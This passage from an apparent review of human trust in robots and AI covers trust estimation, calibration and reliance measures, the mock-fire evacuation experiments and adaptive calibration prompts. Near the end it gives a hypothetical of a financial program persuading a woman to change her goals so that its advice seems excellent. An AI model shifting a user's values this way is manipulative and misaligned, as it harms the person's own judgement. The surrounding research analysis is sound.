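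The estimate goes wrong if the operator takes over for a reason the model doesn't include. For example, she may have received new orders and would have taken over however much she trusted the robot. The takeover is then no evidence about her trust, so the estimated chance that her trust is high should stay at 60 percent instead of falling to 33. Occasional ratings can correct the mistake, which is a good reason to keep asking for them.

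Campagna and colleagues tried to estimate trust from how both the person and the robot moved. Their 14 participants, all students or research staff, each held a beaker while a robotic arm poured coarse salt, presented as a hazardous chemical, into it. Each person did this 16 times, while the arm's speed, height and distance from the body varied. After every pour but the first, participants said whether the latest movement or their previous favourite contributed more to their trust. This gave 15 comparisons per person, or 210 in total.

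The researchers then trained models to predict these choices from features such as the person's reaction time and attention to the task, how well the hand's speed matched the arm's, and how smoothly the arm moved. The best model was right 84 percent of the time. Its *area under the curve* was 0.90, which means it had a 90 percent chance of scoring a movement that a person preferred higher than one she did not. Guessing would give 50 percent.

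These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a factory. The researchers had only 210 samples, so they generated 630 synthetic ones and labelled each according to the five real samples most like it. The paper describes this step as part of preparing the data, before the split into training and test sets. If the test cases came from the combined data, about three quarters of them were synthetic, and a model could get many of those right by memorizing similar real samples. The split also doesn't seem to have kept each participant's samples together, so the 84 percent figure doesn't measure how well the model would predict a new person's choices.

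Applying the model to new people would be a serious test, because the same behaviour meant different things in different participants. Participants as a group tended to prefer movements during which they paid less attention to the task, but one participant tended to prefer those during which they paid more. Campagna and colleagues therefore want to fit the model to each user.

The model also predicts which of two movements a person prefers, not how much they trust the robot. Someone who distrusts both must still choose one. People did not consistently choose smoother movements, and the researchers suggest they may have preferred quick, direct ones. In that case, some choices may reflect impatience more than trust.

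### When the measures disagree

According to *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, behavioural measures often correlate only weakly with questionnaires. In a 2025 review of trust assessment, cited by Campagna and colleagues, Campagna and Matthias Rehm warn that surveys given after a session miss changes in trust and may not reflect what users do. In the experiments on explanations and visibility, for example, people who rated a home robot with visible faults as untrustworthy still carried out its requests, and people who gave Wang's faulty robot high ratings often rejected its bad advice.

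A weak correlation does not mean that either measure is faulty. Suppose people use a robot exactly as much as their trust minus their self-confidence would suggest, and that trust and self-confidence vary equally and independently between people. Even with perfect measurements, the correlation between trust and use would be only 1/√2, or 0.71, because self-confidence accounts for half of the variation in use. Real measurements also contain noise. If 90 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores is genuine, but only 50 percent of the variation in a few observed decisions, the expected correlation falls to

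0.71 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.47

A researcher who found this figure might conclude that trust has little effect on use, although trust is one of only two factors that affect it in this example.

Disuse alone is poor evidence of distrust. Nurses may stop using a robot that delivers medicines because they doubt it will arrive, because they find it quicker to walk, or because they know they will be blamed if a dose goes missing. A questionnaire could help separate these explanations if it asked about the nurses' confidence in themselves and the effort involved, as well as about the robot.

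People may also give a robot a low trust score because they distrust the institution behind it. Wacquez and colleagues point out that institutions design and deploy robots, and that research on social robots almost entirely ignores whether people trust those institutions. A warehouse worker who says she is suspicious of a robot's intentions may be thinking of the employer who put a camera on it, in which case making the robot more accurate would not change her answer.

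In other cases, trust is the wrong thing to measure. *What Are We Measuring?* describes care home residents who talk to PARO, a robotic seal, as if it were a person and are distressed when staff take it away. PARO has no task at which it could succeed or fail, so a questionnaire about its reliability would reveal little about what the robot means to the residents.

To show that people distrust a robot more than a human who performs equally well, researchers also need questions that mean the same thing for both. For example, "deceptive" is an odd word for a forklift, though it would be a serious accusation against a colleague. Malle and Ullman designed their questionnaire for people, robots and even animals, which makes such comparisons easier. But if most participants rate the human on all the moral items and answer "Does Not Fit" for the robot, researchers can fairly compare the two only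 on the performance items.

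## Measuring whether trust fits the machine

A questionnaire can show that nurses trust a delivery robot at 80 points out of 100, but not whether 80 is too much. To measure calibration, researchers also need to score the robot's performance on the same scale. Even if the two scores match, a nurse may be unable to tell which deliveries will go wrong, so some researchers measure how well people tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice.

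### Trust and reliability on one scale

The simplest measure of calibration is a subtraction:

gap = judged reliability − actual reliability

If a robot delivers 75 percent of medicines on time, the gap is +15 points for a nurse who thinks it delivers 90 percent on time, which is overtrust, and −15 for one who thinks it delivers 60 percent, which is undertrust. In Short's snowfall experiments, participants whose forecaster was right 90 percent of the time remembered it as right 84 percent of the time in one experiment and 82 percent in the other, so their gaps were −6 and −8 points.

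This subtraction doesn't work for most trust ratings, because they are not estimates of accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, people gave the 70 percent accurate aid an average trust rating of 57 out of 100, but this does not show that they undertrusted it by 13 points.

Some studies judge whether trust is too high without measuring the machine's performance. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition in policing or payments. They treat "I trust it moderately" and "I mostly trust it" as the healthy answers. But if a payment system almost never confuses two faces, complete trust in its accuracy is more justified than moderate trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* instead asked users whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance, and acknowledges that a direct test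 would need independent evidence of that performance. But people who trust a system too much will probably say their trust matches its performance.

In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, trust and performance could diverge widely. The simulated people trusted the robots most, at 73 out of 100, in a scenario where the robots were unreliable and only 33 percent of tasks succeeded. They trusted them least, at 38, in the scenario where the teams were most productive. These results follow from the rules of the simulation, so they are not evidence of how often real teams behave this way.

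The machine's reliability also varies, so a single number can't describe it. Pagliarani and colleagues treat trustworthiness as dependent on context, and want evidence for the particular users, tasks and surroundings a robot is meant for. A robot's delivery record from quiet night shifts may not apply during visiting hours.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average gap. If half the nurses overestimate the robot by 20 points and half underestimate it by 20, the average gap is zero. Averaging the sizes of the gaps, without their signs, gives the typical nurse's error of 20 points.

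### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See's resolution is how much trust changes when a machine's capability changes. One way to put a number on it is

resolution = change in judged reliability / change in actual reliability

A resolution of 1 means that people's judgements of a machine's accuracy change as much as the accuracy itself, and 0 means that they do not change with it. In the first snowfall experiment, people judged the 70 percent accurate forecaster to be right about 68 percent of the time and the 90 percent accurate one 84 percent of the time. The resolution was therefore (84 − 68) / (90 − 70), or 0.8.

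Good resolution does not guarantee a small gap. Someone who rates every machine 10 points too low has a resolution of 1 and will always pick the better of two machines. But she may do a job herself when the machine would do it slightly better.

Specificity is whether trust differs between a machine's functions, and between moments, as it should. Suppose a hospital robot makes half its deliveries along a corridor and half by lift:

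| Deliveries on time | Actual | Nurse A's estimate | Nurse B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By corridor | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| By lift | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| All deliveries | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both nurses have an overall gap of zero, but only Nurse B knows when to use the robot. Nurse A may carry medicines along the corridor herself and then send the robot by lift with an urgent dose. To detect this difference, a researcher would have to ask about each kind of delivery separately and compare each answer with the robot's record for that kind. Different periods, such as the weeks before and after a software update, also need separate questions and records.

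### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Even Nurse B's estimates are averages, and people have to decide about one piece of advice at a time. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure how well they do this with two rates. Participants answer a question, see the machine's advice, and answer again. The *switching rate*, which the researchers call relative AI reliance, is

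correct switches / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

The *keeping rate*, which they call relative self-reliance, is

correct answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Researchers need a person's initial answer to tell whether the person followed correct advice or had already reached the same conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start.

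Suppose that a doctor and a program each diagnose 100 patients, and each gets 75 right:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 60 | 15 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 15 | 10 |

If the doctor always followed the program, or never did, she would be right 75 times. If she always knew which of them to believe, she would be right 90 times, because at least one of them is right in all but 10 cases. With a switching rate of 0.6 and a keeping rate of 0.8, she is right

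60 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.8 × 15 = 60 + 9 + 12 = 81 times

This assumes that she never abandons a correct answer the program agrees with, and finds no correct answer that both of them missed.

The doctor and the program have equal averages, so the averages give her no reason to prefer either when they disagree. If she tossed a coin each time, both rates would be 0.5 and she would still get 75 right. To do better, she needs rates that add up to more than 1, which means switching more often when the program is right than when it is wrong.

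Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates with 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Keeping rate | 71.9% | 69.5% |
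| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw only the AI's verdict switched their answers in 28 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 30 percent of those where it was right. They were reluctant to change their answers at all, and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take the 72 percent of cases in which people kept their answers against wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it.

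The highlighted words seem to have helped a little. Participants who saw them switched to correct answers more often, a borderline significant difference, and gained more accuracy from the advice. However, they started out less accurate, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Trust ratings were almost the same in both groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown any difference in how people used the advice.

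Other experiments show why reporting the rates separately is useful. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out important features. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who had no explanation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants corrected the AI's wrong advice 40 percent of the time without explanations and 38 percent with them, and the paper found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

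Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches to appropriate reliance, including these two rates, and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. Two studies that both report "appropriate reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

### When distrust is warranted

Low trust is warranted when a machine is unreliable at the task in question. Whether a person should reject its advice also depends on how well she would do without it. Suppose the doctor now has a better program. Both are right on 60 patients, only the program on 25, only the doctor on 5, and neither on 10. With the same rates as before, she is right

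60 + 0.6 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 79 times

This is better than her own 65 but worse than the program's 85. Her behaviour worked well with the equally accurate program, but with the better one she would do best to follow it every time, unless she became much better at spotting its mistakes. Even if she kept every correct answer of her own, she would need a switching rate above 0.8 to beat the program.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a recognisable pattern, from random errors. If all the errors are random, people should always follow whichever source is better on average. They have good reason to distrust a particular answer from a better machine only when something sets the case apart, such as a patient's metal implant, or when they have information the machine lacks.

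The cost of an error matters as well. Suppose an app is right 95 percent of the time when it identifies a wild mushroom as edible. A good meal is worth 1 point to the person who picked it, and poisoning costs 100. On average, eating the mushroom is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 points

She should throw the mushroom away, even though she correctly believes that the app is probably right. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, and choosing not to rely on the app isn't disuse. If she only wanted to identify a mushroom in a photograph, the same 95 percent would be a good reason to accept the app's answer.

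Caution can also be reasonable when nobody has tested a machine. A person who knows nothing about its record can match her trust to its reliability only by luck. Trying the machine is better than refusing it if she can check a few results with little effort or risk, but it makes sense to demand evidence beforehand if the first mistake could kill her.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

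*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in which people can seem to rely on an AI too little, because they often do worse with its help than the AI does alone, and also too much, because many of their individual mistakes come from accepting its wrong recommendations.

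They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. They then compare her score with three others:

- **The baseline** is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
- **The benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to pay off.
- **The constrained benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision maker could get with the same reliance level as the real person.

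The framework divides the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the doctor and the equally accurate program from the earlier example choose between two answers for each diagnosis and disagree on 30 patients. The doctor follows the program on 9 of the 15 patients where it is right and on 3 of the 15 where it is wrong, so her reliance level is 12/30, or 40 percent. The baseline is 75, and the benchmark is 90 if the cases contain enough clues to show who is right.

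An ideal decision maker who followed the program only 12 times would do so for 12 of the 15 patients for whom it was right, and score 60 + 12 + 15 = 87. The doctor's reliance loss is (90 − 87)/15, or 0.2, and her discrimination loss is (87 − 81)/15, or 0.4. She loses twice as much by following the program for the wrong patients as by following it too rarely.

Despite the reliance loss, following the program more often would help her only if she could tell when she is wrong to overrule it. She now overrules it on 18 patients and is right about 12 of them. If she followed it on three of these 18, picked at random, she would on average gain one correct diagnosis and lose two. Her score would fall from 81 to 80, although her reliance level would then be ideal.

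Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where arguments for wrong answers had misled people. Participants relied on the AI too much, but this caused little of their shortfall. Most of it was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people tell where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, rather than adjust their overall trust.

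They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from their judgements. An experiment like this can hardly test whether a person and an AI do better together than the AI alone. Participants had about the same reliance loss whether they saw highlighted words or the AI's accuracy, but those who saw its accuracy had less discrimination loss.

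The benchmark is hard to estimate because real cases, such as written reviews, are rarely identical. If researchers let the ideal decision maker know whether the person or the machine was right in each case, they set the benchmark too high and count bad luck as poor discrimination. If they group similar cases and choose the better of the two for each group, they may set it too low. Guo and colleagues' main figures use the high benchmark, but their conclusions also held when they grouped the cases.

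### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a mock fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). The volunteers, mostly students, did not know there would be an emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot.

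The robot went straight to the room for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, but for the other half it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 followed its directions, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake.

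Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that the figure of 26 out of 26 excludes two people who never left the room and two more whom the researchers removed from the study. Another 16 people took part in small follow-ups, where the robot had broken down, stayed where it was, or pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Of the 42 people in the main experiment and the follow-ups, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

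A later experiment with a smoke alarm had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), about 95 percent of 112 people tested in various conditions followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit.

Robinette's team suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Its label may have contributed, and some participants gave the label as their reason for following it. In Lee and See's terms, they judged the robot by its purpose, although they had evidence about its performance. But there are several other possible explanations:

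- **Participants had already agreed to follow the robot.** Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, point out that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.
- **They may not have noticed the other exit.** Slides by a member of the team, Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot.
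- **They may not have believed in the fire.** Wagner also reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Following a robot is not very risky if one suspects an experiment.
- **They may have been unsure what to do.** According to *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021), people typically conform to robots only when they are unsure how to act.

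Participants said that they trusted the robot, so trust probably played some part. It is harder to establish whether they trusted it too much, because the robot's route in the main experiment led to an exit and there was smoke in the hallway they had come through. The robot's detour showed that it was bad at finding a conference room, which is only indirect evidence of how well it knew the exits. The case for overtrust is stronger for the people who followed it towards the blocked, dark room, but only six people faced that choice.

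Washburn and colleagues tried to test some of these explanations in a university library, where students followed a robot that delivered packages. Nobody opened an emergency exit when the robot stopped in front of it. This is weak evidence against overtrust, because the robot only beeped and the students did not understand what it wanted. On another route, the researchers asked students whether they had noticed an emergency door beside them. They had noticed it in 6 of 14 trials when the robot only made sounds, and in none of 6 when it spoke. This fits the idea that an engaging robot distracts people from their surroundings, but with so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

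People were much less forgiving in a simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online participants find their way out of a virtual maze twice, with the option of a robot guide each time. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds, while others took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Reported trust was 53 percent lower when the robot performed badly, and it closely matched people's decisions to use the robot.

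The maze participants, unlike the people in the smoke, had time to choose and had seen the robot fail at the same task it would perform again. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but they show that people's choices on a screen may be poor predictors of what they do in a smoky building. Neither experiment compared the robot with a human guide who had made the same mistakes, so they cannot show that people overtrust robots in particular.

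### Prompts for people whose trust does not fit

A machine could try to correct poor calibration during use. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a system that monitors when a person relies on a machine and prompts them if that reliance seems inappropriate. They tested four kinds of prompt with 116 people who inspected roads for potholes in a drone simulator. Participants could use the drone's automatic inspection, whose reliability varied with the weather.

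The basic logic is to compare what the person does with who would do better:

| | Person uses automatic inspection | Person inspects by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine would do better** | No prompt | Possible undertrust: prompt |
| **Person would do better** | Possible overtrust: prompt | No prompt |

Suppose a person finds 80 percent of potholes by hand, and the drone finds 90 percent in clear weather but 60 percent in rain. The system prompts her to reconsider if she keeps using automatic inspection after it starts to rain, or keeps inspecting by hand after the sky clears. A single choice may be weak evidence of how much she trusts the drone, so it is safer for the system to wait for several before prompting her.

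According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, prompts that appeared only when a system detected overtrust or undertrust improved both trust and team performance. With such prompts, people do not have to watch a permanent display of the machine's reliability, which can add to their workload. The same paper describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses the predictions to decide whether to show the cue.

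*Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies the idea to explanations. It proposes giving people reasons in favour of an AI's answer only when their trust is low, because supporting reasons at other times could encourage them to accept wrong answers. For the doctor and the equally accurate program, this would work if it raised her switching rate more than it lowered her keeping rate.

These systems need a good estimate of how reliable the machine is at that moment. If rain is a known problem for a drone, the system can warn people about it, but if the drone's camera has slipped out of position unnoticed, the system may encourage people to trust the drone when they shouldn't. These systems also have to infer trust from people's behaviour, which has other causes. For example, someone who inspects by hand for practice doesn't need a reminder that the drone is better.

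### Is calibration the right goal?

Some critics object to the idea of a correct amount of trust. *Between map and maze*, a review of research on trust in healthcare AI, argues that the words "overtrust" and "undertrust" imply a universal standard for how much people should trust a system. The objection is fair when researchers call a high questionnaire score overtrust without measuring how well the system performs, but it is weaker when they specify the task, the alternative to the system and the consequences of an error, because the standard then depends on the situation.

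Benk and Sokol made a broader criticism in October 2026. They think calibration deals with only one part of a decision, though they do not deny that trust matters. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the path must first settle what she wants, such as speed or shelter, then choose how to decide, and only then choose a path. One strategy is to delegate the choice by following the program's advice. She could also follow a rule, such as never walking on in a thunderstorm, or take a small step that she can reverse. She can use calibration to judge whether the program is trustworthy enough to make the choice, but not whether she should delegate it or whether she has asked the right question.

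They add that an AI can change the standard by which people judge it. For example, a financial program might persuade a woman to care more about her income in retirement than about leaving money to her children. She may later rate its advice as excellent because it serves the goal the program gave her. Her trust would look well calibrated by her new standard but much too high by her old one.

Benk and Sokol address the possible objection that calibration only needs better mathematics, using Guo and colleagues' framework as an example. The framework assumes that researchers know the possible outcomes and what each is worth, so Benk and Sokol think it works well only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. This limits where researchers can use the formulas, but many decisions meet the condition. For example, a hospital can record whether a medicine arrived on time, and an engineer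 can find out whether a pump was faulty.

Personal and moral advice often can't be checked against a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) notes that such questions may have no single correct answer. It examines how people choose between an AI adviser that agrees with them about what to do and one that agrees with them about the values behind the decision. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A person could therefore follow advice that suits her while overlooking reasons she would reject.

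For decisions like these, Benk and Sokol would judge the process by whether the person considered her goals and used a suitable strategy. They admit this is hard to accept in practice, because few people would call the hiker's choice successful after she injured her head, even if she had made it carefully.
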